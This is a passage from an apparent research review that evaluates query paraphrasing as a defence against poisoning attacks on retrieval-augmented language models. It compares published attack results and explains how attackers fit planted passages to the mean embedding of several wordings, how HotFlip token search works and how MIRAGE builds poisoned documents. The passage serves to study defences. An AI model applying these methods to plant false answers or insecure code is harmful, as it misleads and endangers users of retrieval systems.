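The benchmark also includes expanded versions of each collection, with many extra passages that give the correct answer. On ordinary NQ, most searches return only one such passage when there is no attack. On the medium-sized expansion of NQ, the black-box attack's F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.48 and its ASR from 62 to 11 percent. On the medium-sized expansion of HotpotQA, F1 fell from 1.00 to 0.50 and ASR from 81 to 20 percent.

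Those drops are far larger than the number of poisoned passages would suggest. In the original experiment on NQ, PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 76 percent of the time with only two poisoned passages out of five. The models and scoring differ, so the figures can't be compared directly, but the passages that replace the poisoned ones seem to matter a great deal. If paraphrasing replaces a poisoned passage with an irrelevant one, the retrieved text still contains little evidence against the attacker's claim. A collection with plenty of correct passages provides that evidence and also makes a poisoned passage easier to displace.

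One result from the same benchmark is more favorable to rewriting. Zhang and colleagues built a chat system that rewrites each user message in light of the whole conversation before it searches. They split each target question into sub-questions over several turns and scored the answer to the last one. The attacks worked less well, which they attribute to the rewriting because it produces a search question that the planted passages were not built for. But because the target question was split up, the last search may have differed from it in more than wording, and the model could also draw on the earlier turns. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about paraphrasing a single question.

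### Is a single planted passage easier to stop?

One might expect paraphrasing to work better against an attacker who plants only one passage, because the attack fails if paraphrasing pushes that passage out of the top five.

However, a lone poisoned passage is also harder to push out of the top five, because five clean passages have to outscore it. A paraphrase that lets one or two clean passages into a context full of poisoned ones might only move a lone poisoned passage down a rank or two within the top five.

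The most direct evidence suggests that this second effect is strong. Chen and colleagues planted a single PoisonedRAG document per question in their biomedical collection. The document reached the top five in 68.9 percent of trials when they paraphrased the question, and in 69.6 percent when they paraphrased only the retrieved passages, which can't change the ranking.

CorruptRAG, a later attack, is designed to work with only one planted passage per question. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of it on NQ. Paraphrasing raised the ASR of CorruptRAG-AS from 89 to 96 percent and lowered that of CorruptRAG-AK from 88 to 83 percent. The researchers must have planted several passages per question, though, because the F1 scores without a defense were 0.86 and 0.95. With one planted passage and five retrieved, precision can't exceed 0.2, which caps F1 at 0.33. The test shows that paraphrasing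 is weak against passages individually written to be as persuasive as possible, but not how often a single copy would succeed against paraphrasing.

The rise for the AS version shows that rewording a query can also help the attacker. Dahal and Xiong make the same point about other defenses. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, a filtering defense called TrustRAG removed the attacker's string from 20 answers and added it to 20 others, so ASR did not change. When they read the 20 additions, 14 mentioned the false claim only to question or reject it. The published ASR figures for paraphrasing are all net results, so they could hide similar offsetting changes.

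Planting fewer passages weakens the attack mainly because one passage is less persuasive than five. With Llama-3-8B, Dahal and Xiong found the attacker's string in 60 percent of HotpotQA answers after planting one passage, compared with 96 percent after planting five. A judging model classified only 35 percent of the one-passage answers as endorsing the false claim. On NQ, 64 percent of the one-passage answers contained the string and 42 percent were judged as endorsing the claim.

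In the PaLM 2 experiment, cutting the poisoned passages in the context from five to one lowered the attacker's success rate by 43 to 58 percentage points, while paraphrasing lowered it by at most 12. Against this attack, a defender would gain more by making it hard to plant several passages on the same subject than by paraphrasing the question.

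## Do the results hold for other attacks and other kinds of data?

PoisonedRAG tries to make the system give a false answer. Other attackers may want a refusal, an evasive reply, insecure code or a wrong statement about a picture. Researchers have tested paraphrasing against at least five such attacks, each with planted items built only for the original question or task. Four of the attacks kept most of their success, as PoisonedRAG did, but paraphrasing nearly stopped the fifth, called jamming.

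### The five attacks and their results

Jamming attacks leave the user without an answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) shows that a single planted "blocker" document can make the model refuse the target question, for instance by responding that it lacks information. A business could use this to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary, and a refusal gives the user nothing to fact-check. DEJA, an attack presented in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), is harder to notice because the model responds fluently without committing to an answer. Asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California", it discusses the song and then cites conflicts between sources that the attacker has made up.

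HijackRAG is an older attack that plants instructions instead of false facts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested it in *HIJACKRAG* by trying to make the model print a fixed phrase whatever the user asked.

The last two attacks target other kinds of data. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) attacks programming assistants that look up code examples before writing code. The attacker adds a security weakness of their choice to a sound example and claims in a comment that the code is safe. *Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) presents MM-MEPA, an attack on systems that retrieve captioned pictures. The attacker plants a false caption without changing the picture.

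In the table, "success" means that the attacker got the outcome they wanted. The ranges span results from different answering models and, in some cases, different retrievers or types of refusal.

| Attack and data | Paraphrasing model, paraphrases per question | Retriever, k | Retrieved, before → after | Success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming, NQ | GPT-4-Turbo, 5 | GTR-base, 5 | over 97% → 59–79% | 32–72% → 2–16% |
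| DEJA, NQ | GPT-4.1 mini, "several" | Contriever, 5 | 98% → 94% | 97% → 91% |
| DEJA, FiQA (finance) | same | same | 98% → 97% | 98% → 95% |
| DEJA, HotpotQA | same | same | 100% → 100% | 85% → 84% |
| HijackRAG, NQ | not stated | Contriever-ms, 5 | 99% → 91% | 90–96% → 79–80% |
| HijackRAG, HotpotQA | not stated | same | 100% → 95% | 92–97% → 88–90% |
| HijackRAG, MS-MARCO | not stated | same | 98% → 91% | 90–94% → 83–86% |
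| CodePoisonRAG, Java and C | not stated | jina-embeddings-v3 and a reranker, 3 | 85 of 85 → 85 of 85 | 79 of 85 → 78 of 85 |
| MM-MEPA, MMQA (pictures) | GPT-4.1 mini, 1 | CLIP, FLAVA, OpenCLIP, SigLIP, 1 | 38–87% → 39–86% | 37–92% → 36–87% |
| MM-MEPA, WebQA (pictures) | GPT-4.1 mini, 1 | same four, 2 | 11–94% → 11–94% | 24–67% → 21–63% |

HijackRAG plants five passages per question, so its retrieval column gives the share of those passages that reached the top five. The other attacks plant one item per question. The retrievers listed for DEJA and HijackRAG are inferences. DEJA's figures before paraphrasing match its paper's figures for Contriever. HijackRAG's figures match a version of Contriever trained further on MS-MARCO, although plain Contriever is the paper's stated default. The jamming range leaves out one retrieval figure of 7 percent, which is probably a misprint because the other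 two figures for the same answering model are 68 and 69 percent.

### Why paraphrasing worked against jamming

Paraphrasing removed 78 to 95 percent of the jamming attack's success, depending on the answering model and the type of refusal the attacker wanted. In the other four tests it removed no more than 18 percent. With Llama-3.1 8B and an "I don't know" refusal, the jamming rate fell from 69 to 5 percent. The 69 percent comes from a sample of 100 questions and the 5 percent from a sample of 50, so the percentages are rough, but sampling error can't explain a gap that large.

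Retrieving fewer blockers explains less than half of the drop in jamming. In the Llama-3.1 case, the share of blockers that reached the model fell from about 97 to 73 percent. If the blockers that still reached it had worked as often as before, the jamming rate would have been about 52 percent. Most of the protection therefore came after retrieval, when the model answered the query despite having the blocker in its context.

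The likely reason is how the attacker builds the blocker. It starts with a copy of the question, followed by 50 tokens that an automated search finds. The search tests each candidate on the complete system, with the original question and the clean passages that question retrieves. A paraphrase changes the question in the prompt and may also change the clean passages around the blocker. The tokens seem to depend on that exact setting, much like the gibberish jailbreak suffixes that Jain and colleagues broke by rewording. Blockers also transfer poorly between models. A blocker built against one of the six open models in the main tests jammed another at most 19 percent of the time.

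Shafran and colleagues also built blockers from a plain instruction to refuse, which jammed up to 90 percent of questions on NQ. Their paraphrasing test appears to cover only the optimized blockers. A plain instruction doesn't depend on how the user phrases the question, so it would probably keep working whenever the system retrieved it. HijackRAG, which relies on planted instructions, still succeeded on at least 79 percent of questions after paraphrasing. If optimized blockers stopped working, an attacker could switch to instructions, although some models are trained to ignore those.

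The jamming test also measured how paraphrasing affected a system without any poison. Depending on the model, 5 to 14 percent of paraphrases lost an answer that the original question had received, and 6 to 10 percent gained one. With Mistral, 12 percent lost an answer, while blockers jammed only 2 to 4 percent of paraphrased questions. Some paraphrases were bad. For example, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote "why do we celebrate holi festival in hindi" in Hindi, and Llama-2-7B misread it as a question about Passover.

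### Copied questions and fluent text

DEJA also plants one document that starts with a copy of the question, yet paraphrasing hardly affected it. On NQ, 94 percent of its documents still reached the top five, compared with 59 to 79 percent of the blockers. The rest of a DEJA document is fluent prose about the subject, which the retriever can still match when the question is reworded. In a separate test on HotpotQA, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues removed the copied question from the document, and the success rate fell only from 81 to 74 percent. The jamming and DEJA tests used different retrievers and paraphrasing models, so the fluent text may not account for the whole difference.

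The HotpotQA result for DEJA is weaker evidence for paraphrasing than it appears in the table. The published percentages fit a sample of 87 questions. If that was the sample size, paraphrasing reduced evasive replies from 74 to 73 but raised outright refusals from 10 to 12, so one more question went without a useful answer.

HijackRAG gives the clearest measure of how paraphrasing affects a copied question, because the rest of each passage contains only instructions unrelated to the question's subject. When Zhang, Li and colleagues left out the copy, none of the passages reached the top five results in any collection. With the copy, 98 to 100 percent did, and 91 to 95 percent still did after the query was paraphrased.

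On MS-MARCO, PoisonedRAG lost more of its passages to paraphrasing than HijackRAG did, even though PoisonedRAG's texts are on topic. The retriever may explain this, because Contriever-ms has had extra training on real search questions and may place two wordings of the same question closer together than plain Contriever does. The paraphrases may also have been milder, but no one can check that without knowing which model wrote them or how.

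HijackRAG's success rate fell by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop, from 96 to 79 percent, on NQ with LLaMA2. On NQ, the success rate fell by more than the 8-point drop in retrieval for all three answering models, so some of the protection seems to come from changing what the model reads, as with jamming and PoisonedRAG.

### Code that matches a task

With programming requests, the attacker has no sentence to copy. In CodePoisonRAG, the attacker guesses a task that someone will want done, such as writing a function to download a log file, and plants one insecure example of it. The attacker doesn't need to know how the user will phrase the request. The match between the request and the planted example depends on what the code does, which a faithful paraphrase has to preserve.

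Gadey and colleagues planted 85 examples in a collection of 12,053 clean ones. The system ranks examples by embedding similarity, then a reranker reads each candidate together with the request and picks the final three. Paraphrasing lowered the average similarity between a request and its planted example from 0.7722 to 0.7237, but each planted example stayed in the top three for its request. The paper does not give the similarities of the competing clean examples. If they fell by about as much, paraphrasing hardly changed the gap between planted and clean examples.

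The test favored the attacker in two ways. The collection is small, so a planted example may have had few competitors for the same task. Each test request also describes the function of one planted example, so it probably fits that example better than a real programmer's request would. Still, when the researchers tried 50 programming tasks they had built no examples for, a planted example reached the top three for 8 of them, and 6 of those 8 led to code with the weakness.

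The fall from 79 to 78 successes is a net figure, like those Dahal and Xiong found for a filtering defense. Successes fell by one for each of two types of weakness and rose by one for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into user input.

Even a perfect retrieval defense would have left some vulnerable code. When Gadey and colleagues replaced the planted examples with sound versions, Code Llama still wrote the same weakness for 25 of the 85 tasks. The poison therefore accounted for about 54 of the 79 vulnerable outputs, and paraphrasing reduced the total by one. CodeGuarder, a defense that adds security advice to the prompt, lowered the total from 79 to 60, even though 84 of the planted examples stayed in the top three results.

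### Pictures with false captions

The picture tests should have suited paraphrasing well. On MMQA, a set of 230 questions, the system keeps only the best-matching captioned picture, so a single clean entry that outranks the false one removes it completely. Before paraphrasing, three of the four retrievers chose the false caption for only about 40 percent of questions, which suggests that the clean and false entries often had similar scores. The attacker also controls only part of the score, because the system compares the question with the picture as well as the caption.

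Paraphrasing had almost no effect on retrieval. Across the eight combinations of retriever and question set, the share of questions for which the false caption was retrieved changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and it rose in five of them. Edemacu and Shokri kept the paraphrases mild by telling GPT-4.1 mini to preserve the exact meaning and level of detail, and by using a low temperature to limit variation. Heavier rewording might have had a larger effect.

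The attack's success rate still fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of retriever, answering model and question set, by up to 4.5 points, but users did not get more correct answers. On MMQA, accuracy fell in seven of eight combinations, by up to 3.9 points, and on WebQA it barely changed. The original PoisonedRAG test had left open whether a lower attack success rate would mean more correct answers.

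The scoring makes the small drops harder to interpret. Edemacu and Shokri count an attack as successful when the model's answer appears in the false caption. With CLIP as the retriever and BLIP-2 as the answering model on MMQA, the success rate is 50 percent, although the system retrieved the false caption for only 40 percent of questions. Some answers must therefore have matched a false caption that the system had not retrieved, perhaps because a short answer happened to occur in it. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, as with the string matching used for PoisonedRAG.

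### Who ran the tests

In all five tests, the attack's designers evaluated the defense themselves, as Zou and colleagues did. An attack that survives the defense makes a stronger paper, and the designers choose the paraphrasing model, its instructions and the retriever. None of the five papers reports tuning the defense, for instance by comparing mild and heavy rewordings or by choosing the paraphrase that moves the question furthest. The results therefore show how well a quick, standard version of paraphrasing works. A defender who put as much effort into paraphrasing as the attackers put into their planted items might do better.

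Researchers may also be less likely to publish an attack that simple rewording defeats, which could add to this bias. However, Shafran and colleagues did publish one, and wrote that paraphrasing "appears to be an effective defense" against it. Other researchers who retested PoisonedRAG found a smaller effect from paraphrasing than its designers had. The designers' interest in their own attacks is a reason for caution about the exact figures, but there is little sign that it has hidden a strong defense.

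The tests also limited the attacker. The researchers knew that the system would paraphrase the questions, but they did not adapt the planted items to this.

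## What happens when the attacker expects paraphrasing?

A real attacker could prepare for paraphrasing. Zou and colleagues described the defense publicly in 2024, and anyone can ask a language model for likely rewordings of a question before planting a passage.

### Why the attacker's knowledge matters

Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an attacker knows how the system works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applies that assumption to defenses for language models. It argues that researchers usually test these defenses against a fixed list of known attacks, or against an optimizer that isn't adapted to the defense. The same habit in image recognition led to many published defenses that later researchers broke with variants of simple, known attacks.

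Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection and chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each one. Their methods included reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

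None of the 12 defenses rewords a query, but one of them, MELON, resembles paraphrasing because it relies on text the attacker can't see. It runs the model a second time with a hidden request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. An automated search got past MELON 76 percent of the time without knowledge of the defense, and 95 percent with full knowledge. With paraphrasing, the hidden text is the reworded query. The attacker can make reasonable guesses about its wording because it has to mean the same as the original.

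An attacker who prepares for a defense doesn't always defeat it. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) optimized attacks to evade its own filter for poisoned passages. They succeeded up to 35 percent of the time, more often than earlier attacks on the filter but less often than attacks on a system with no defense. They also required optimizing each passage individually, which made them much slower. A test of paraphrasing should therefore measure how much of the success lost to paraphrasing the attacker regains by preparing, and how much extra work the preparation takes.

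The result also depends on how much the attacker knows. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who are unaware of a defense from those who know it is in use, those who also know which model it relies on, and those who know every setting. Against paraphrasing, an attacker who knew only that the defense was in use would generate rewordings with a model of their own choice. An attacker who also knew which model the system uses could generate them with that model.

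### Aiming at several wordings at once

An unprepared attacker maximizes the similarity between the poisoned passage p and one question q. To prepare for paraphrasing, he collects n wordings of the question, q₁ to qₙ, and maximizes the average similarity to all of them:

average = (1/n) × [E(q₁)·E(p) + … + E(qₙ)·E(p)]

This looks like n problems at once, but E(p) appears in every term and can be taken outside the bracket:

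average = m·E(p), where m = (1/n) × [E(q₁) + … + E(qₙ)]

The vector m is the mean of the question embeddings. The attacker computes it once, then runs the same search as before with m in place of E(q). If the retriever uses cosine similarity, the attacker scales each question vector to length 1 before averaging, and also scales the passage vector to length 1. The mean is then somewhat shorter than 1, but its length is fixed during the search, so it doesn't affect which passage scores best.

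Preparing for paraphrasing takes the attacker very little extra computation. By default, Chang and colleagues try 5,000 candidate prefixes in each of 30 rounds, so they embed up to 150,000 texts to build one planted passage. To prepare for ten wordings of a query, the attacker also has to generate the wordings and compute ten more embeddings.

A simple case shows how much the attacker could gain. Suppose that every pair of wordings has a cosine of c, including the unseen wording the system will search with. If the passage's vector matched one wording exactly, its similarity to the unseen wording would be c. If it pointed exactly along the mean of n wordings, the similarity would be

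c / √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × c)

With c = 0.9, aiming at one wording gives a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the system's search vector, and aiming at the mean of five gives 0.938. An unlimited supply of wordings would give 0.949, so five provide most of the benefit. With five wordings, the distance between the attacker's target vector and the search vector, which sets the earlier limit on how far a rewording can change a margin, falls by about a fifth, from 0.447 to 0.351.

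A similarity gain of 0.04 is modest, but it could return a passage to the top five if paraphrasing had pushed it just below the cutoff. It would make no difference to a passage already well inside the top five.

The average is also only a substitute for the share of wordings that retrieve the passage, which the attacker wants to maximize but can't calculate without knowing the scores of the competing clean passages. A few wordings can fail even when the average is high. If some users type full questions and others type two or three keywords, the mean might fall between the two groups and suit neither. The attacker could then plant a separate passage for each group.

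### The test on eleven collections

Chang and colleagues tested this form of preparation in January 2026. They took 100 target questions from each of their 11 collections and planted one instruction per question behind a fitted ten-token prefix. The retriever was a small open model, gte-modernbert-base, and they measured the retrieval success rate for the top five results.

The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the system searched with the original question that the prefix was built for. In the second, the prefix stayed the same, but the system searched with five paraphrases of each question, and the researchers averaged the results. In the third, the researchers fitted the prefix to the mean embedding of one set of paraphrases, and the system searched with a different set. The sets were separate so that the attacker would not have seen the test questions in advance.

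The table shows the results that the paper gives as numbers. Some undefended figures are missing from the paraphrasing results, so the undefended figures marked with an asterisk come from the paper's main retrieval experiment, which used the same prefix length.

| Collection | Original question | Paraphrased, unprepared attacker | Paraphrased, prepared attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-MARCO | 69.8% (74.0%*) | 67.9% | 79.1% |
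| SCIDOCS | 100%* | 95.8% | 97.6% |
| TREC-COVID | 87.6%* | about 44% | "restored" |
| NQ, HotpotQA, FEVER, FiQA, DBPedia, SciFact, NFCorpus | 98–100%* | above 90% | "restored" |

The eleventh collection, ArguAna, consists of arguments and uses whole passages as questions. Its rate without a defense was 77.5 percent, but the discussion of paraphrasing does not mention ArguAna separately.

Even when the attacker had not prepared for paraphrasing, the planted text reached the top five for more than 90 percent of paraphrases in eight of the collections. The paraphrases may have been mild. They came from a small open model trained on ChatGPT's rewordings. In the paper's example, the model changes "Is it possible to open" to "Would it be feasible for me to establish" but leaves the second half of the question almost intact. Heavier rewording might have kept out more of the planted texts.

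Chang and colleagues' figures show a large effect from paraphrasing only on TREC-COVID. They also describe MS-MARCO as one of the two collections with larger drops, which is misleading because the rate there fell by less than two points, from 69.8 percent to 67.9 percent. The attack did comparatively badly on MS-MARCO even with no defense.

They also stress that on MS-MARCO the prepared attacker did better against paraphrasing (79.1 percent) than the unprepared one did with no defense (69.8 percent). That 9.3-point gain may be due to chance, since the MS-MARCO rate in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 13.6 points between runs with different random starts. Paraphrasing could also have helped the attacker by reducing competition from clean passages, since Li and colleagues found that it hurt their retrieval most on MS-MARCO.

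On SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers, preparing for paraphrasing raised the rate from 95.8 to 97.6 percent. Chang and colleagues present this as restored effectiveness, but in their main experiment the undefended attack reached 100 percent, with no variation between runs, so preparation regained only 1.8 of the 4.2 points lost. This is consistent with the geometry, in which averaging over wordings recovers only part of the lost similarity.

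### Why TREC-COVID was different

On TREC-COVID, paraphrasing alone roughly halved the unprepared attacker's retrieval rate, from 87.6 to about 44 percent. The rate also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points, but the drop is more than three times that size. Chang and colleagues do not explain the drop, though their other results offer some clues.

In experiments, the attack's success depended on how similar the fifth-best clean document was to the question. On MS-MARCO, that similarity averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. On NFCorpus it was only about 0.64, and the attack never failed. TREC-COVID consists of about 171,000 research papers on COVID-19 and related coronaviruses, so a question about the disease probably has many closely matching clean documents that compete with the poisoned ones.

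Strong competition can't be the whole explanation, because MS-MARCO also had it and hardly changed. The number of planted texts close to the cutoff may matter more. On TREC-COVID, a five-token prefix brought the planted text into the top five for only 7.6 percent of questions, while a ten-token prefix did so for 87.6 percent. That 80-point increase was the largest among the 11 collections. It suggests that for most questions the last few tokens barely lifted the text into the top five, so a small loss of similarity could push it out again. On MS-MARCO, the same five extra tokens added 39 points. Its questions may divide more sharply into those where the attack succeeds easily and those where it fails whatever the wording.

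When a planted text did reach the top five on TREC-COVID, it was usually at or near first place, which seems to count against this explanation. But if many papers on the same disease have almost equal similarity scores, a slight drop in the planted text's score could move it from first place to sixth or lower. The paraphrasing model may also have handled medical terms badly and moved these questions further than others.

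Chang and colleagues say that preparation restored the attack's effectiveness on all datasets, but they give exact figures only for MS-MARCO and SCIDOCS, and they describe even the partial recovery on SCIDOCS as "restored." The extent of the recovery on TREC-COVID is therefore unclear. If the prepared attack reached only 60 or 70 percent there, paraphrasing would still have some value for collections with many documents on one subject. If it returned to about 88 percent, no collection with a reported figure would show a large lasting benefit.

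The test probably favored the attacker in one respect. The paper names only one paraphrasing model, so the attacker and defender may have used the same one. If they did, the attacker was preparing for the kind of phrasing the defender's model produces. A defender who used an unusual model or instruction might keep more of the protection.

The test also gave the attacker access to the embedding model, which an attacker still needs when preparing for more wordings. A prefix fitted to the smallest Qwen3 embedding model reached the top five only 10 percent of the time when the system used an OpenAI model. Prefixes fitted to OpenAI's model transferred better, averaging 74 percent across the models tested.

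### When the search system already rewrites the question

Some systems already rewrite questions to improve search. Chang and colleagues saw this when they gave assistants built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a tool for searching one employee's mailbox from the Enron email collection. An assistant asked how many deal discrepancies occur daily and which types are most common might search for just "deal discrepancies", which changes the wording much more than an ordinary paraphrase does.

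The attacker had fitted each planted email to the full question without allowing for rewriting. With a fitted ten-token prefix, the email still reached the top five results in 98 to 100 percent of trials. An email that began with a copy of the question usually did as well, but in one task, where the rest of the planted text had little to do with the question, the rate fell to 56 percent with GPT-4o and 63 percent with GPT-4o-mini. Combining the prefix with a copy of the question brought the rate back to 100 percent. The test covered only ten questions about one mailbox, so it is weak evidence about larger collections, but it suggests that an attack can survive substantial rewriting even if the attacker doesn't predict the exact search terms.

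### Preparing the false answer as well

These figures from Chang and colleagues cover only retrieval. In several earlier tests, part of paraphrasing's effect came after retrieval, when the model read a differently worded question and didn't follow the poisoned text. An attacker can't use the mean embedding to prepare for that, because the answering model doesn't respond to the average of several questions. He has to run a model on each wording and check whether it gives the false answer.

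*Confundo* accounts for paraphrasing during training. It trains a small language model to write poisoned passages, rewarding it when a passage is similar to the question and when it gets a stand-in answering model to give the target answer. Both rewards are averaged over a small set of paraphrases of the question, so the model learns to write passages that work for several wordings. Most of the computation happens during training, and afterward the model can quickly write a passage for a new target question.

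When Llama-3-8B answered questions about the Harry Potter books, paraphrasing the questions lowered Confundo's success rate from 88 to 81 percent. The success rates of older attacks in the same comparison, including PoisonedRAG, fell by 40 to 50 percent. Chen and colleagues built MIRAGE for a range of likely questions, and in their own test paraphrasing lowered its success rate by about three percentage points.

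A loss of 40 to 50 percent is far larger than PoisonedRAG's loss in the tests by Zou and colleagues or in the later retest, which found almost no change. Conditions were harder for the attacker here, who planted one text per question in a system that cut documents into pieces of 128 tokens and gave the model only the top three. Confundo's designers also had an interest in showing that older attacks are fragile. Their comparison still suggests that in some systems paraphrasing can substantially weaken an attack that wasn't trained for it, and that an attacker who trains for it can avoid most of that loss. Training for paraphrases may not explain the whole difference, since they also trained Confundo against three embedding models and against having its text cut in two.

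Preparing for paraphrasing matters most in jamming, the only attack that paraphrasing nearly stopped. The search for blocker tokens runs the complete system on each candidate, so preparing for five wordings would take roughly five times as many model runs, and the search might not find tokens that work for all of them. Shafran and colleagues did not test this, so the strong result for paraphrasing against jamming applies only to an attacker who hasn't prepared for it.

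### When the attacker rewords the passage

Munir and colleagues tested the reverse situation, in which the system searches with the original question and the attacker rewords the copy of it inside the passage to avoid detection. Their defense, TRIS, includes a filter that discards passages whose opening words overlap too closely with the question. The filter easily catches a black-box PoisonedRAG passage, but rewording the opening avoids the overlap.

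With Contriever and five planted passages per question, an average of 4.97 reworded passages reached the top 50 on NQ, compared with 5.00 for exact copies. On HotpotQA, all five reworded passages reached the top 50. Over 100 NQ questions, rewording kept about three of the 500 planted passages out of the top 50.

It is much easier for a passage to rank in the top 50 than in the top five, and Munir and colleagues searched only a subset of each collection, which probably left the planted passages with fewer competitors. The result shows that a reworded copy stays close to the question, but it doesn't show that the copy would be retrieved by a system that uses only the top five passages from all of Wikipedia.

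After the rewording, the attack success rate with no defense fell from 55 to 45 percent on NQ and rose from 70 to 77 percent on HotpotQA. With 100 questions per collection, the standard error of each difference is 6 or 7 points, so either change could be due to chance.

Rewording had a much larger effect on the filter, which went from catching most planted passages to removing about one document per hundred NQ questions. With both the overlap filter and a second filter that groups passages by their embeddings, the attack succeeded on 3 percent of NQ questions when the passages contained exact copies and 32 percent when they contained reworded copies.

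An attacker with several passages could combine the two kinds of preparation by opening each passage with a different wording of the question. The system's paraphrase would then probably be close to at least one opening, and the attacker would not need access to the embedding model. Munir and colleagues searched only with the original questions, so they did not measure how well this would work against a system that paraphrases.

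## How do attacks work that are not built for one wording?

An attacker who prepares for several paraphrases still starts from one question they expect someone to ask. Other attackers know only the topic of the questions, or have seen no questions, and must build passages that the retriever will return for many wordings. Rewording a question against these attackers only replaces one wording they never saw with another.

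### What the attacker has to know

The oldest attack not built for one wording comes from *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023). It needs a sample of questions but not the one a user will ask. MIRAGE, by Chen and colleagues, needs no sample. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who must know the exact question but keeps it, and any paraphrase of it, out of his documents, so the attack does not depend on the question's wording.

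The table orders the attacks by what the attacker must know about users' questions. Apart from the CamoDocs row, it follows Chen and colleagues' comparison.

| Knowledge of users' questions | Attack | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question | PoisonedRAG, HijackRAG | The retriever's parameters, for the white-box versions |
| The exact question | GARAG | The retriever's outputs |
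| The exact question | PARADOX | Knowledge of the collection |
| The exact question | CamoDocs | A stand-in embedding model |
| A sample of questions on the topic | Zhong and colleagues | The retriever's parameters |
| A sample of questions on the topic | DIGA | Nothing further |
| No questions | LIAR | The retriever's parameters and knowledge of the collection |
| No questions | MIRAGE | Stand-in models and a genuine document on the subject |

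Chen and colleagues treated AgentPoison, BadRAG and TrojanRAG as a separate kind of attack and left them out of their experiments. These attacks rely on a secret trigger, such as a particular word, and the retriever finds the poisoned document only if the user's question contains it. Rewording the question might delete the trigger, but the attacker first needs a way to insert it into someone else's question.

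### One passage for many questions

Zhong and colleagues' attack is designed only to get a passage into the search results, not to control the answer the model gives. The attacker sorts a large set of training questions into clusters and builds one passage per cluster, maximizing the passage's average similarity to that cluster's questions. This amounts to maximizing similarity to the cluster's mean vector, as with a set of paraphrases.

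The attacker builds the passage by replacing its tokens one at a time. With the retriever's parameters, he can compute a gradient g, the direction in which changing a token's vector would raise the similarity fastest. He then estimates the gain from any replacement:

estimated gain = g · (vector of new token − vector of old token)

Calculating the gradient g once is enough to rank the whole vocabulary, so the attacker only has to test the most promising tokens. This method, called HotFlip, tends to produce gibberish.

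The clusters matter because a mean vector is useful only when the questions resemble each other. Suppose every pair of questions in a large group has a cosine similarity of c. A passage whose embedding points exactly along the group's mean will have a similarity of about √c to a new question from that group. For paraphrases with a c of 0.9, that similarity is 0.95. For looser groups, using invented values, it falls to 0.71 when c is 0.5 and 0.45 when c is 0.2, and many clean passages would probably score higher than 0.45. Tighter clusters raise c, but the attacker then has to plant more passages.

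This limit applies to cosine similarity. With Contriever's unscaled dot products, a passage with a long vector can score well against a much wider range of questions.

Zhong and colleagues found that retrievers trained on labeled examples, such as DPR and ANCE, were harder to attack, but the success rate still exceeded 50 percent with up to 500 planted passages, less than 0.02 percent of the collection. They also report high success rates after planting the same passages in collections from other fields, including financial documents and online forums, and searching with questions the attacker had not seen. However, *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes that the attack assumes access to a complete set of training questions, which an outsider may not have.

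Later tests suggest that the attack depends heavily on the retriever. Li and colleagues fitted strings using the same design. The strings worked for most new NQ questions with Contriever but for far fewer with newer retrievers, and they almost never worked on a retriever they weren't fitted to.

Chen and colleagues' retest seems to contradict that last finding. They fitted each document to one embedding model, BGE-M3, and attacked a system that used another, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The documents still reached the top five for 66 percent of biomedical questions, probably because they also contained readable text on the subject. When the system retrieved one, the language model repeated the false claim 38 percent of the time, which would be unlikely if the documents were only gibberish.

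DIGA, which evolves a document through random changes, did much worse in the same retest: its planted document reached the top five for only 0.8 percent of biomedical questions. However, the test allowed only one planted document per question, while both DIGA and the attack by Zhong and colleagues were designed for an attacker who could plant several.

GASLITE, an attack by Ben-Tov and Sharif, targets questions about a single concept. Such questions should resemble each other more than questions drawn from a whole collection do, so a mean vector should represent them better.

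### How MIRAGE simulates the questions

The MIRAGE attacker can't see the collection, the retriever, the answering model or any user's question, and he plants only one document. He starts from a genuine document, such as a medical paper, that states the fact he wants to falsify.

In the first stage, the attacker simulates user questions because he doesn't have real ones. A language model lists the genuine document's main claims and writes questions about them in the roles of six kinds of user. The roles come from David Ellis's 1987 model of how people search for information. For example, a novice asks for basic definitions, a critic probes a claim's limits, and an analyst asks for exact figures. The model writes three questions per claim in each role, so an attack on a single fact has 18 questions. It also drafts the poisoned document, which keeps the style and structure of the genuine one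 but changes the targeted fact.

In the second stage, the model works one question from each role into the draft's prose. Chen and colleagues limit the number because too many questions would make the text awkward and its vector less specific. The questions also presuppose the true fact, so the model has to include them without putting that fact back into the draft.

The third stage refines the document against stand-ins for the parts of the system the attacker can't reach. A stand-in retriever measures the document's average similarity to six simulated questions, one per role. A stand-in answering model reads the genuine and poisoned documents together and answers a simulated question, and a judging model decides whether the answer supports the false claim. Both results are put on a scale from 0 to 100 and count equally:

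score = 0.5 × retrieval score + 0.5 × misleading score

A language model compares the best and worst versions so far, explains why one did better, and writes six revisions of the best. The process repeats for up to 20 rounds but stops early after three rounds without improvement.

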